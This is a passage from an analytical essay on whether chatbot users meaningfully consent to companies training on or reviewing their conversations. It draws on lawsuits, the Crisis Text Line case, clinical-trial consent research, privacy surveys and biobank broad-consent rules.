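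Requests for secrecy are a problem for the argument that accepting the terms settles the matter. A user who accepts a policy allowing human review and then types "don't tell anyone" has given the company two pieces of evidence about her wishes. The second is more recent, more specific and in her own words. A bank clerk who heard the same request would not tell the customer that a leaflet in the lobby had already settled it. OpenAI could reply that the user means only that the chatbot should not repeat the secret to other people, but a contractor who reviews the conversation is also another person.

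Constantin argues that *EDPS v SRB* settles the important point, that OpenAI had to inform people when it collected their conversations, whether or not a contractor could work out who wrote a prompt. This is right about who has the duty and when. OpenAI's policy mentioned service providers and the company had a help page, so a court would have to decide whether these were clear enough to fulfil the duty. However, the judgment concerns a duty to inform, which a company can fulfil completely without obtaining anybody's consent.

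Two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action the same month. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* summarises their allegations that OpenAI misled them about how private their conversations are and that "strangers" at outside companies review millions of chats without users' consent. Cox's report supports the claim that outside contractors read large numbers of real conversations. The figure of millions and the charge that OpenAI misled users come from the plaintiffs, who will have to prove both.

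Anthropic confirmed to 404 Media that it, like OpenAI, uses human review. Constantin reports that the review applies to users who switch the setting on and that the company removes account identifiers beforehand. Some of those users will simply have left the setting on.

### Children and people in crisis

The argument from terms assumes that the user is an adult who could have read them and declined. Many people who confide in assistants don't fit that description. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Mining Kids' ChatGPT Data To Train LLMs* reports that in October 2026 a proposed class action alleged that OpenAI took "vast amounts of highly sensitive and valuable data" from millions of young users without valid consent and trained its models on it.

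The law treats a child's agreement as weaker than an adult's. In most US states, including California, a minor can generally cancel a contract. Federal law requires online services to get a parent's verifiable consent before collecting personal information from a child under 13, if the service is aimed at children or knows it is dealing with a child. Under the GDPR, when an online service relies on consent, a parent must give or authorise it for children under 16, although member states may lower the age to 13. OpenAI's terms set a minimum age of 13 and require users under 18 to have a parent's permission.

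Requiring a parent's permission puts the burden on the child, who is least able to meet it. A 14-year-old who wants to ask about a quarrel with her mother is unlikely to ask her mother for permission first, and the company knows this. In such a case, the company has a record that the child went ahead but no record of the parent's permission, so the argument from recorded agreement is weak.

Children can permit some uses of what they tell an assistant, because whether a child is capable of consenting depends on the decision. A 14-year-old can understand that the assistant will use what she tells it to give her advice. Agreeing to training is different, because the effects of training are hard to picture and a company cannot reliably undo them. Parental consent does not remove the difficulty, since a parent may be agreeing to the reuse of the child's complaints about that parent. A provider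 could avoid most of these problems by not training on the chats of users it believes to be children.

Adults in acute distress raise a similar problem, which a charity faced before today's AI assistants existed. Crisis Text Line is a US non-profit whose volunteers exchange text messages with people who may be suicidal, abused or harming themselves. In January 2022 Politico reported that the charity had shared data from these conversations with Loris, a for-profit company it had helped create. Loris used the data to develop customer service software. The charity owned part of Loris and had been promised a share of its revenue.

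Crisis Text Line defended the arrangement by saying that it had removed identifying details before sharing anything, that the income would help support a free service, and that Loris would spread what the charity had learned about talking to people with empathy. It also said that texters had consented. Their first message received an automatic reply with a link to the charity's terms, which ran to about 50 paragraphs, and a notice that continuing to text meant accepting them.

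The first parts of this defence have some force. Texters probably suffered no direct harm if the details really had been removed, and money for a crisis line saves lives. But these are reasons to think the sharing was justified, not that anyone agreed to it, and the claim about consent is very weak. A person who texts in the middle of the night because she is thinking of killing herself will not stop to read 50 paragraphs. If she did read them and objected, she would have had to stop texting. Simmons's condition that objecting must not be extremely detrimental rules out silence as consent here more clearly than in almost any commercial case.

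The charity ended the arrangement within days of the report and asked Loris to delete the data. The researcher danah boyd, a member of the charity's board, wrote that she had supported the sharing and now thought it had been wrong.

Unlike callers to a crisis line, most users of an AI assistant are not in crisis, and the company cannot know in advance which of them will be. It can often tell once a conversation has begun, however. A system that recognises suicidal messages well enough to show a helpline number could also flag those conversations and keep them out of general training. The company might still want to use some of them to improve its safety systems, and would then need a justification other than the user's acceptance of the terms.

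### Why a contract can bind someone who did not consent

When two parties understood a deal differently, contract law has to decide which of them bears the consequences. If a company presents its terms clearly and a user accepts them unread, US courts hold her to them, because she could have read them and the company could not have known that she didn't. This rule is sensible for the clause that xAI wanted to enforce, which required lawsuits to be heard in Texas. Every lawsuit has to take place somewhere, and a careless customer can fairly be expected to put up with that inconvenience.

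Consent is meant to give people control, which they don't exercise if they have no idea that there is anything to decide. Many US states, for example, now require specific consent before students practise pelvic examinations on patients under anaesthetic, because hospitals had relied on general forms. Patients had signed those forms and agreed to treatment without knowing that such examinations might happen.

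A person can also give valid consent without being bound by a contract. A well-informed 17-year-old who tells a company that it may use her conversations to help other people has plausibly given morally valid consent, even if the law would let her cancel the contract. Someone who consents can also usually withdraw that consent for future uses, whereas a party to a contract generally cannot leave just because she regrets it.

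Developers are still right that reliance matters. A company that reasonably believes a user agreed may be blameless, like the clinician who used the Scottish syringe, even if she did not agree. But the belief has to be reasonable, and the company is in a good position to test it. It designs the screens, employs people who read what users write, and can survey users about what they understand. If it learns that many users don't know that people read their chats, a stored record of acceptance no longer gives it good reason to believe that any particular user agreed.

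A company would not have to make 900 million people study its terms to ask for their consent. It could leave the clause on which court hears disputes in the small print and ask users, on the screen where they type, whether a stranger may read what they write.

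## What do people misunderstand when they confide in an assistant?

Medical researchers have asked people directly for consent for decades, yet many who agree still misunderstand what they have joined. The best-known mistake is the therapeutic misconception, in which participants believe that researchers designed the study to treat them individually. Paul Appelbaum, Loren Roth and Charles Lidz described it in 1982, after interviewing psychiatric patients who had enrolled in clinical trials.

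*Clinical Trials and Medical Care* (Henderson, Churchill and colleagues, 2007) summarises what the interviews found. Patients often believed that someone had picked their medication because it was best for them personally, even though the trials assigned treatments at random, compared some patients with others who got a placebo or no treatment, and used double-blind procedures, under which neither patients nor doctors know who is getting what.

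The mistake matters because a trial can depart from good individual care. A doctor who is only treating a patient can change a dose that isn't working, but a trial typically follows a strict protocol. A patient who doesn't know this cannot weigh what she might give up by taking part. Henderson and colleagues add that people who lacked information essential to their decision can be wronged even if the trial does them good.

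### Misconception, misestimation and hope

Henderson and colleagues propose that a person has the misconception if she does not understand that the defining purpose of clinical research is to produce generalisable knowledge, whether or not participants also benefit. They list five things she should understand: the purpose is scientific, some procedures serve only the science, the risks and benefits are more uncertain, the protocol is strict, and the clinician is also an investigator. Researchers can turn each into true-or-false statements, such as "Every procedure in the study exists only to help the patients in it."

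Even experts disagree about some of the right answers. At a workshop in 2005, specialists considered whether a study aims to help only its own patients, only future patients, or both. Everyone rejected the first answer but split over the other two. In a survey of American oncologists that Henderson and colleagues cite, 20 per cent said that the main societal purpose of research was to ensure state-of-the-art therapy for participants. Any figure for how common the misconception is therefore depends on what the researchers counted as a mistake.

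Expecting too much benefit is a different error. *Therapeutic misunderstandings in modern research* describes how the bioethicists Sam Horng and Christine Grady distinguish therapeutic misconception from therapeutic misestimation, in which a participant greatly overestimates the likely benefit or underestimates the risk. They regard the misconception as always ethically problematic, because the person has mistaken one kind of activity for another. How much a misestimation matters depends on its size and on who makes it. A professional violinist who badly underestimates the chance of nerve damage in her fingertips has made a more serious mistake than most patients would by getting the same number wrong. A patient who knows the odds and hopes to beat them has made neither error.

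The broadest evidence on what participants understand comes from *Participants’ understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (Tam, Huy and colleagues, 2015), which pooled 103 studies covering 135 groups of participants or, in many paediatric trials, their parents.

| Element of consent | Share who understood it |
|---|---|
| Freedom to withdraw at any time | 75.8% |
| That they were taking part in research | 74.7% |
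| That taking part was voluntary | 74.7% |
| Potential benefits | 74.0% |
| Purpose of the study | 69.6% |
| Potential risks and side effects | 67.0% |
| Confidentiality | 66.2% |
| Availability of other treatment after withdrawing | 64.1% |
| That the trial compared treatments | 62.9% |
| No therapeutic misconception | 62.4% |
| Able to name at least one risk | 54.9% |
| Placebo | 53.3% |
| Randomisation | 52.1% |

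These figures probably overstate how well participants understood. Studies that asked open-ended questions found lower understanding of several elements than studies that offered a choice of answers, where people can guess. Tam and colleagues defined therapeutic misconception as unawareness that success was uncertain, which is closer to what Horng and Grady call misestimation, so that figure should be read with caution. *Clinical features of Parkinson’s disease patients are associated with therapeutic misconception* notes that researchers have recently challenged the view that the misconception is common, and that for a long time they had no generally accepted way to measure it.

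Critically ill participants were less likely than others to understand confidentiality, so people who confide in an assistant may understand it least when they are in the most trouble. Participants' understanding also did not improve over 30 years, despite many efforts to improve consent. Tam and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including that trials have become more complicated and that people may already understand as much as they are going to.

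### Mistaking a confidant's manner for a confidant's duties

The parallel mistake with an assistant would be to believe that because it behaves like a confidant, it has a confidant's duties. The woman who asked for help with an email after her miscarriage probably got a sympathetic reply. If a doctor or a close friend had answered her in the same tone, she could reasonably have expected them to keep the news to themselves. Many people confide in assistants. In DuckDuckGo's *Survey* (2026), a third of users said they tell chatbots things they keep from other people, though the company sells itself on privacy and so has an interest in the result.

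For *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (2025), Kwesi, Cao and colleagues interviewed 21 US adults who used general-purpose chatbots for mental health support at least once a month. In the interviews, held in August and September 2024, seven participants said they believed that HIPAA, the US health privacy law, or similar rules protected their conversations. But HIPAA covers only certain healthcare organisations and the firms that work for them, and most chatbot services are neither. Kwesi and colleagues conclude that participants confused human-like empathy with human-like accountability.

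One participant assumed that ChatGPT's terms of service promised her confidentiality. She had always signed papers with her therapists that bound them to secrecy. She had signed nothing like that with ChatGPT, but said, "I assume that's on what I click to agree and submit." The company could cite that click as evidence that she accepted its uses of her data.

Seven out of 21 people is not a reliable estimate for users in general, especially since they all came from one online recruitment platform. Thirteen participants worried that their chats might reach employers, insurers or other outsiders, and one doubted that any law protected her. But 17 had only vague ideas of how companies store or use what users write, and 13 said they never read privacy policies.

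The analogy with clinical trials is imperfect in several ways. Most trial participants know that they are in a study. They have usually met the researchers and signed a form with the word "research" on it, and their mistake is about what the research involves. The woman hasn't joined anything that looks like a study. If she doesn't know that the company trains on chats, she is aware of only one of its two purposes and so can't have confused them.

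A trial participant is also right that her doctor has professional duties to her, and is mistaken only about how the study limits them. A user who thinks an assistant has a therapist's duties is further from the truth, because an assistant has no licence to lose. But the user's mistake is less likely to affect the help she gets. Randomisation can give a patient a worse treatment. Training on the woman's message doesn't make her email any worse, but she loses control over who uses her words.

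The mistake that Kwesi and colleagues found, believing that HIPAA protects chats, also differs from the therapeutic misconception that Appelbaum, Roth and Lidz described, because it concerns a company's duties rather than the purpose of research. A closer test for a mistake about purpose would adapt the workshop's question and ask users whether a company keeps their chats only to help them, only to improve its products, or both.

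### What users know

*Hoovered up as a data point* (Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 211 people in the UK who used an assistant at least monthly. The recruitment materials left out the word "privacy" so as not to attract people who already cared about it. Of the respondents, 75.8 per cent had heard that companies may train on chats, and 39.8 per cent had heard that a developer's staff may read them. Only 28.9 per cent knew that they could opt out of training, and 7.1 per cent had done so.

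Respondents also saw a mock settings screen and chose the most likely effect of opting out. Of these, 54 per cent correctly said it would stop future training but leave in place what the model had already learned. Another 36 per cent thought it would also remove those learned patterns, and 10 per cent thought it would do nothing. When Malki and colleagues asked about deleting chats, 43 per cent expected the patterns to disappear at once or within days. Someone who believes this may leave training on because she thinks she can undo it later. *Towards Trustworthy AI* (2025), a study of problems reported by users, found that Gemini users were similarly surprised when their data remained after they took steps they expected to erase it.

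People can have heard of training without understanding it. Malki and colleagues suspect that their respondents took "training" to mean improving an app in some general way. In medical research, *How about me giving blood for the COVID vaccine* (Maxwell, Bravo Chamorro and colleagues, 2023) describes interviews about a standard consent form with participants in dengue studies in Colombia and Nicaragua, or their parents. The form explained that genetic studies examine information passed from parents to children. Of the 44 people who discussed that version of the form, 24 had no idea what genetic studies were. The sentence "We use your chats to train our models" is shorter than that explanation and gives a newcomer less information.

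*Privacy-Preserving Behaviour of Chatbot Users* (Ive, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) gives a more alarming figure in its abstract, that 76 per cent of users lack a basic understanding of privacy risks. The similar figure in Malki and colleagues' survey, 75.8 per cent, is the share who did know about something. The 76 per cent is also doubtful. The study had only 41 participants, mostly university students and staff, and 71 per cent of them recognised at least two of the three privacy risks on its questionnaire. The only result that comes to 76 per cent is the share who took no more than one measure to protect themselves when talking to chatbots, so the figure seems to describe what people did and is poor evidence of what they understood.

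Many users know that they are poorly informed. In *From Awareness to Practice*, Gumusel, Yan and Otenen (2026) surveyed 267 US users recruited through social media and personal contacts. On a scale from 1 to 5, respondents averaged 2.30 for feeling well informed about how chatbots handle data, 2.38 for reading the policies, and 1.98 for confidence that chatbots handle their data responsibly. Unlike the users who believed HIPAA protected them, these respondents seem distrustful of the companies and aware that they are missing something. A respondent to Malki and colleagues described the same position: "you’re not sure what you’re even being asked permission for".

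Someone who falsely believes nobody will read her chats has no reason to hesitate, whereas someone who knows she is uninformed can at least decide whether to take the risk. Her decision is still a poor basis for consent if she cannot tell what the risk is.

People can also fail to recall what they know when they need it. Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, watched ten computer science students use a simulated version of ChatGPT for tasks such as drafting emails and summarising documents, without telling them that the study was about privacy. In the first session, the students concentrated on the tasks and showed little concern for the sensitive details in them. In the second, a panel appeared whenever they tried to send a message containing names, addresses or similar details. The panel let them disguise these details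 and included a shortcut to the training opt-out. The students became more aware of privacy and did more to protect it.

The study is small, and because the panel always came second, some of the change may have come from practice. The details in the tasks were also invented, so the students had less reason to protect them than the woman has to protect her own. But the students were training to build such systems and still needed a reminder. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), a study of people who use chatbots for mental health, likewise found that people who knew more about data practices were not reliably more concerned or more likely to protect themselves. One well-informed participant kept such conversations almost entirely to Claude because of Anthropic's better privacy protections. Choosing Claude would not by itself keep those conversations out of training, which is on by default for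 Claude too.

### Which mistakes defeat consent?

If the woman never learned that staff may read her chats, she never consented to human review, so there was no consent for a mistake to invalidate. The harder cases involve people who seem to give permission while believing something false. Suppose she read a notice saying that her chats would help improve the company's models and left the switch on, all while believing that medical privacy law covered whatever she wrote.

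On the most demanding view, any material mistake defeats consent. A mistake is material if the person would have refused without it. The reasoning is that consent gives people control over what others do to them, and the woman did not exercise that control if she agreed only because she had the facts wrong. It makes no difference whether her mistake came from the assistant's warm manner, a friend or a television drama.

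On this view, an uninformed choice is still valid if the person would have agreed anyway, which may include many of Malki and colleagues' respondents, who were not much troubled by training. But the view has uncomfortable results. Nearly half of the trial participants in Tam and colleagues' analysis did not understand randomisation. If many of them would have refused had they understood it, then on this view a large share of medical research has gone ahead without valid consent. The view also makes permission depend on facts that the other party may be unable to discover. Dougherty, by contrast, would say that the owner of the summer house permitted the Labrador despite her mistake about its breed.

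A defender can answer that consent may be invalid without anyone being to blame, as with the clinician who used the Scottish syringe. This is fair when the mistake is hidden and peculiar to one person. It helps AI companies less, because published research now describes several mistakes their users make and roughly how common they are.

A second view holds that whether a mistake invalidates consent depends on how the mistake arose. People are generally responsible for their own false beliefs, since otherwise nobody could safely rely on a "yes". But a person may not rely on a "yes" they got by creating a false belief or knowingly taking advantage of one. On this view, the woman's consent is invalid if the company led her to believe that medical confidentiality applied, or knew that users like her believed this and chose not to correct them.

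It is hard to establish whether a warm interface causes such beliefs. Kwesi and colleagues report what participants said about their beliefs, and people don't always know where their beliefs came from. One man's reasoning, that a chatbot with a database of research should also have access to laws like HIPAA, had little to do with warmth. There is better evidence that conversation makes people reveal more. Ive and colleagues asked participants ten questions through a simple chatbot and ten through an online form, on topics such as pets and morning routines. Answers to the chatbot scored 15.0 on average for how much they revealed, against 12.0 for the form. Some of the difference may be ordinary chattiness, and participants knew that the researchers would keep their answers private. The experiment does not show that a conversational format misleads people about who will see their answers.

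Warmth is also part of good help. A cold reply to a woman who has just described a miscarriage would be worse than a kind one, and replying kindly is not a claim about data retention. If she asked whether the conversation would stay private and the assistant wrongly said yes, the company would clearly be responsible for her mistaken belief. It would share responsibility if its advertising compared the assistant to a therapist or a trusted friend.

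It is easier to show that a company exploited a mistake than that it caused one, because exploitation requires only that the company knows about the mistake and benefits from leaving it uncorrected. The company does not need to know which users are mistaken, because it writes one notice for everybody. If a third of users believe that opting out erases what a model has learned, one more sentence beside the opt-out switch would correct most of them. A company that leaves the sentence out because including it would lead more people to opt out is exploiting the mistake.

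The view most favourable to companies is that adequate disclosure is enough. On this view, whoever asks for consent must provide the relevant facts in a form that an ordinary person could understand, and what the person makes of them is up to her. Millum and Bromwich come close to this with their short list of what a person must understand. *Why ‘understanding’ of research may not be necessary for ethical emergency research* argues for relaxing the requirement of understanding in emergencies, mainly in obstetric care. A woman having a dangerous labour cannot study a trial's design, and insisting that she understand it could prevent research that would help women like her. An AI company faces no such emergency, so it can explain what it will do with a chat before training on it.

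Even on this view, much depends on what counts as adequate disclosure. In a clinical trial, it normally means a written explanation and a conversation with someone who can answer questions. A help page provides only the written explanation, and only to users who look for it. A company that makes its assistant warmer also has to make its notices plainer, because users may reasonably give more weight to an assistant that answers like a friend than to a line of grey text saying that staff may read chats.

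Companies may fear that plain notices would drive users away. *Reducing therapeutic misconception* (Christopher, Appelbaum and colleagues, 2017) tested a similar worry in a randomised experiment with hypothetical clinical trials. People who received an extra explanation of the scientific reasons for the way trials work scored lower than the others on a measure of therapeutic misconception, and were not significantly less willing to take part. Agreeing to a hypothetical trial commits people to nothing, so real recruitment might have suffered more. The result is still evidence against assuming that people agree only because they have misunderstood.

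The three views still disagree when a company gives a much more prominent warning than a help page. Suppose the company states directly above the text box that staff may read chats and that medical confidentiality does not apply. The woman reads this, but the assistant is so kind to her that she decides the warning cannot apply to conversations like hers. If adequate disclosure is enough, she has consented. If any material mistake defeats consent, she has not. On the remaining view, the answer depends on what the company knew. If its own tests had shown that the assistant's manner led users to discount the warning, it could not rely on her agreement. This seems the fairest result, because the company can test and change its warnings, while she can only go by what is on the screen.

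## Does continuing to share show that people accept the reuse?

Many people who say they worry about privacy hand over personal information anyway. Researchers have called this the privacy paradox since 2007, and some lawyers and economists conclude from it that people accept what companies do with their data. If they are right, users' misunderstandings matter less than they seem to, because people's continued sharing shows what they want.

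Many people continue to share information with chatbots. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 49 per cent of US adults used chatbots in 2026, up from 33 per cent in 2024. Solove (2021), in *The Myth of the Privacy Paradox*, carefully sets out but rejects the argument that people's choices show how much they value privacy more reliably than their survey answers do. Economists call the choices revealed preferences and the answers stated preferences. Proponents trust the choices more because people can tell a survey that privacy matters without giving anything up. Martin and Nissenbaum (2016), in *Measuring Privacy*, summarise the conclusion of those sceptical about privacy concerns as "people care about privacy, but not that much".

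Solove describes a German experiment in which two online shops sold the same DVDs, one of them for a euro less. The cheaper shop required customers' date of birth and monthly income, the other only their year of birth and favourite colour. Three-quarters of the participants said they had a very strong interest in data protection, but nearly everyone chose the cheaper shop. In a study from 2000, online shoppers agreed in writing to the sale of their data to an unnamed buyer, then readily answered a humanlike shopping bot's personal questions, many of which were unimportant to the purchase. Lior Strahilevitz and Matthew Kugler's findings come closer to showing consent, since people tended to think they had authorised controversial practices by Google, Yahoo and Facebook, whether they had read a vague or a precise description of them.

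Ignorance explains only part of this behaviour. In Malki and colleagues' survey, only about one in four of those who knew about the training opt-out had used it. *PrivacySIM* (2026) summarises a study of chatbots in group chats, in which even highly aware users typically kept using the chatbots because they were useful. A company could argue that the woman who described her miscarriage accepted the reuse in return for a useful service, like everybody else, and that it would be condescending to tell her otherwise.

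### What a choice reveals

Solove answers that attitudes to privacy are general, whereas a decision to disclose is a judgement about the risk of giving particular information to a particular recipient. Someone may sell her address to a retailer for a dollar because she expects it to be used for catalogues, but she would refuse the same offer from a stalker. The DVD customers were dealing with shops that had to follow European data-protection law, so they may have expected little harm. Their purchases show that they would not pay a euro to keep their income from a shop, but not that they do not value privacy.

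This defeats the broad version of the argument, but a company can still argue more narrowly that, whatever the woman thinks about privacy in general, she took this risk with this assistant. However, taking a risk doesn't mean permitting what might happen. Someone who walks home through a park known for robberies accepts some danger of being robbed, but a robber would still wrong her.

She is also choosing between help with training and no help at all, so her typing doesn't show whether she would prefer the same help without training. An opt-out switch offers that option, so companies' best behavioural evidence of acceptance is that most people who know about the switch leave it alone. But only those who don't mind training can be said to accept it. Others mean to change the setting but never get round to it. Still others may have given up, which Solove considers rational, since nobody can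 keep track of how thousands of organisations combine and analyse their data.

People's choices about privacy also depend on whether they already have it. Solove cites a study by Angela Winegar and Cass Sunstein in which people would pay about $5 a month for data privacy but wanted $80 a month to give it up. Under an opt-out default, users have to go to some trouble to get privacy, and people seem to value it much less in that position than when asked to give it up.

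People may also confide in a chatbot for reasons that have little to do with how their data is used. Cao, Laabadli and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes*, interviewed 21 US users who had perceived empathy from a chatbot. Most did not believe AI could care about them as people do, but its detailed understanding and usefulness still led them to share more sensitive information. If people disclose more because the help is better, how much they disclose is weak evidence of what they think about training.

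In *Breaking the Privacy Paradox*, Martin (2020) tested whether people's expectations of privacy end when they disclose something. In one survey, 381 people each rated their trust in 40 imaginary websites. Selling visitors' data to a tracking company lowered trust by 49 points on a sliding scale, about as much as a hacker downloading user records did in a parallel survey. But removing names and using the data to improve the site's own service raised trust by 9 points. People still had expectations of privacy after disclosing, and those expectations allowed at least one further use, the one that AI training most resembles.

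Martin also had people play a game for money. Each player could keep 30 cents or pass it to a website, which would then have 90 cents to share or keep. In the first round, 73 per cent passed the money to a website that protected its users' privacy, compared with 64 per cent for one that sold access to its users' behaviour through an advertising network. By the fourth round, the gap had narrowed to three points (81 and 78 per cent). The players' own data was not at stake, so the game mainly measured distrust of companies that sell data. Still, some players kept their 30 cents because of that distrust when they could have earned more by cooperating.

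### What 300 ChatGPT users thought appropriate

In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025) asked 300 US ChatGPT users directly about further uses of their chats. Of these users, 82 per cent rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, and on average they doubted that their chats would stay private. Yet 47 per cent had discussed health or wellness with ChatGPT, and 35 per cent had discussed their finances.

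Each participant also read 30 short scenarios in which an organisation received their ChatGPT conversations. The researchers randomly varied seven features:

- who received the conversations
- where the recipient was based
- its purpose
- which conversations it received
- whether anyone had asked or told the participant
- whether the conversations were anonymous
- whether they still contained identifying details

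Participants rated how appropriate each use was and how much it would concern them, giving 9,000 judgments on each scale.

In the baseline scenario, a US hospital received all of a person's conversations to improve users' experience with AI. The person had been asked for consent, and the conversations had been anonymised and identifying details removed. Tran and colleagues' statistical model gave this scenario an estimated score of 41 out of 100 for appropriateness and 62 for concern. The table shows the estimated effect, in points, of changing one feature at a time. Asterisks mark statistically significant effects.

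| Change from the baseline | Appropriateness | Concern |
|---|---|---|
| Told about the collection instead of asked | −0.4 | +0.2 |
| Neither asked nor told | −4.2* | +2.4* |
| Conversations not anonymised | −1.4* | +1.1 |
| Identifying details left in | −2.0* | +2.3* |
| Recipient is a big technology company | +1.3 | +0.2 |
| Purpose is training future AI models | −0.4 | +0.5 |
| Purpose is personalised advertising | −0.7 | +0.1 |

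Tran and colleagues' estimates support the claim that users care about being told, which is weaker than their conclusion that users care about being asked. Telling people did no measurably worse than asking them, and the margin of error makes a gap of more than about two points unlikely. However, participants read only that someone had asked for their consent, not whether they had given it. Anyone who imagined saying no had good reason to call the use inappropriate, so the experiment doesn't test the effect of consent itself.

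All the safeguards together made only a modest difference. Without any of them, the estimated appropriateness rating falls from 41 to about 34, and it is still below the midpoint even with all of them. The 41 is an average rating, not the percentage of people who approved. Individual ratings varied widely, with a standard deviation of 31 points, so people disagreed much more than any of the safeguards could account for.

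Recipient and purpose had no detectable effect, which is surprising because contextual integrity predicts that both should matter, and Martin's respondents reacted strongly to the sale of their data. One explanation is that the conversations had already gone to another organisation in every scenario, and people who object to that may not much care which one. Another is that participants skimmed. When Tran and colleagues made people in a pilot spend at least five seconds on each scenario, the survey took notably longer, and they dropped the rule. A hurried reader might notice the safeguards more easily because they had their own sentences at the end of each scenario, while the recipient and purpose shared one long opening sentence. If participants did skim, the small effects may understate how much people would care about a real case.

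The scenarios also leave out the most common case, in which a provider trains on its own users' chats. In separate questions that came closer to this case, participants were on average willing to give a chatbot access to their chat history in return for more personalised answers (63 out of 100), but unwilling to give it their search history (35) or email (17). Many users therefore seem content for an assistant to use what they have told it to help them better. This supports some uses of memory more than it supports training a model that everyone uses.

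### Why volunteers may welcome training

A 2026 preprint from Clemson University seems to suggest the opposite. In *Understanding People's Willingness to Participate in Human-LLM Conversational Interaction Research Studies*, Alzughbi, Park and Knijnenburg showed each of 157 US participants 12 descriptions of studies that involved talking to a language model. Participants were willing to take part in 61 per cent of the studies. The prospect of model training made them more willing, although the increase was significant only when training would tailor the model's answers to their own needs. Training for general accuracy made a study seem more useful and more appropriate, but did not significantly increase willingness to join it.

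Much of the difference between the Clemson results and those of Tran and colleagues comes from the setting. The Clemson participants were considering an invitation, so they knew they would be contributing data and could decline before disclosing anything. Tran and colleagues asked people to judge the sharing of conversations that those people had already had for their own purposes. The Clemson descriptions also presented training as a benefit and did not mention that a model might memorise what someone wrote. Alzughbi and colleagues acknowledge that this wording may have contributed to the positive response. Nobody invited the woman to contribute anything, and training a model on her email will not necessarily make it work better for her.

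Both studies found that people's responses depended in large part on whether they would be told about the reuse. The Clemson participants were less willing to take part if researchers would reuse their data without contacting them again. Overall, they responded about equally well to a promise to inform them, a chance to opt out and a requirement to opt in. But in the scenario closest to the woman's case, where a study about medical advice would use their data to improve accuracy, they felt safer and trusted the researchers more if they could opt in.

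Anonymity mattered more than any other feature. More than 80 per cent of responses were favourable when the data was fully anonymous, against about 40 per cent when it included the participant's name and email address. This is a problem for AI companies because free text like the woman's is very hard to make fully anonymous. Alzughbi and colleagues warn ethics boards that "participant indifference should not be interpreted as blanket permission" to weaken protections, since people may not know the risks of training.

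### Approval and permission

A recent DuckDuckGo survey of the US public found more unease about AI training than Malki and colleagues did. In the survey, 58 per cent of respondents were uncomfortable with companies using their conversations to train AI, including 30 per cent who were very uncomfortable. PPC Land's *DuckDuckGo survey finds 56% of AI enthusiasts confide secrets to chatbots* (2026) reports that DuckDuckGo ran the survey itself in June 2026, using an online panel of 1,944 adults, and did not weight the results. CyberInsider notes that DuckDuckGo also runs Duck.ai, a chatbot service that it promotes as more private than its rivals.

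There is less evidence about advertising in chatbots. Tran and colleagues' participants rated the sharing of chats for personalised advertising about as poorly as sharing for other purposes. They were close to neutral (47 out of 100) about letting their chat history improve product recommendations. Martin's respondents trusted websites less when the sites used data to target advertising than when they used it to offer discounts, tailor services or improve the site. These results don't show how people would react to an advertisement based on a conversation about a miscarriage.

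If a flawless survey found that 90 per cent of users approved of training, a company would have good evidence that most of its users find the practice acceptable, and good reason to expect many to agree if asked. It still would not have anyone's consent, because, as Simmons pointed out, being willing to consent is different from consenting. The woman might also be in the other 10 per cent. Users cannot give permission for one another, and their views differ. One person in the Clemson study wrote, "I honestly do not care who has my data", while another did not want to contribute to the development of language models "in any way".

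The same reasoning applies when surveys are unfavourable to companies. A user who understands the training setting and deliberately leaves it on has consented, even if 58 per cent of the public would be uncomfortable in her place.

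## Can a person agree to uses that nobody has yet specified?

Even a user who deliberately leaves the training setting on does not know everything her chats will help to build. The company may use them to train models it has not yet designed, for products nobody has thought of. Medical researchers faced a similar problem when they began storing blood and tissue for studies they had not yet planned.

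A biobank is a store of biological samples, usually combined with information about the donors' health. Much of its value comes from questions that researchers think of after collecting the samples. The older model of consent, in which researchers describe one study and ask each person to join it, is poorly suited to such research. UK Biobank recruited 500,000 people between 2006 and 2010, as Caulfield and Murdoch (2017) note in *Genes, cells, and biobanks*. If scientists proposed 100 studies a year and had to ask every donor about each one, they would send 50 million requests annually, some of them to people who had moved or died.

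Many biobanks adopted broad consent instead. Donors agree once, usually when they give the sample, to future studies that the biobank describes only in general terms. An ethics committee normally checks that each new study fits what the donors agreed to. The table compares broad consent with other forms, drawing on *It is an entrustment*, an article about African biobanks, and Staunton and Moodley's *Challenges in biobank governance in Sub-Saharan Africa* (2013).

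| Form of consent | What the donor permits |
|---|---|
| Specific | One study, which the researchers describe beforehand |
| Broad | Future studies of a general kind, within stated limits and under oversight |
| Blanket | Any future use, without limits |
| Tiered | Whichever option the donor picks, such as broad consent, a fresh request each time, or a committee's decision |

Writers draw the line between broad and blanket consent in different places. The definition in *It is an entrustment* allows broad consent to cover research "of any kind at any time", provided there is appropriate governance. *Critical consideration towards broad consent by patient experts* (Van Gils-Schmidt, Hinrichsen and colleagues, 2025) describes broad consent as typically limiting the type of research too, for example by excluding commercial use. The stricter definition is more useful, because a donor who accepts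 research of any kind has only the overseers to protect her.

### What the US and European rules allow

The Common Rule is a set of US regulations for federally conducted or supported research on people. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026), a 2017 revision added broad consent as an option. Before that, if the original consent form did not adequately describe a new use of identifiable samples, researchers had to find the donors and ask them, remove the identifiers, or persuade an institutional review board (IRB), which reviews the ethics of research, to waive consent.

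According to *Understanding Broad Consent* (Maloy and Bass, 2020), a broad consent form must describe the types of research that may follow in enough detail for a reasonable person to decide whether to agree. It must also specify which samples or information researchers may use, what kinds of institution may use them and for how long, although the period can be indefinite. If donors will not be told about particular studies, the form must state this and add that they might have refused some of them. A chatbot's equivalent would be a notice that the company may use people's chats in ways they would have refused if asked.

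Researchers who obtain broad consent get a lighter review. The institutional review board checks that the donors gave that consent, that it covers the new study, and that the researchers will protect privacy adequately.

The provision covers very little because it concerns only the reuse of identifiable material. US researchers can remove the identifiers from samples and health records and then use them without consent, notice or outside oversight, as Rothstein, Rajasekaran and Dove (2025) explain in *Reconsidering Open‐Ended Consent for Biospecimen and Health Record Research*. Researchers who need the identifiers can seek a waiver of consent. Some institutions have decided that broad consent isn't worth the trouble. The University of Oregon's IRB does not plan to offer it, partly because investigators would need a sophisticated system to track who had agreed, according to the university's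 *Broad Consent* page.

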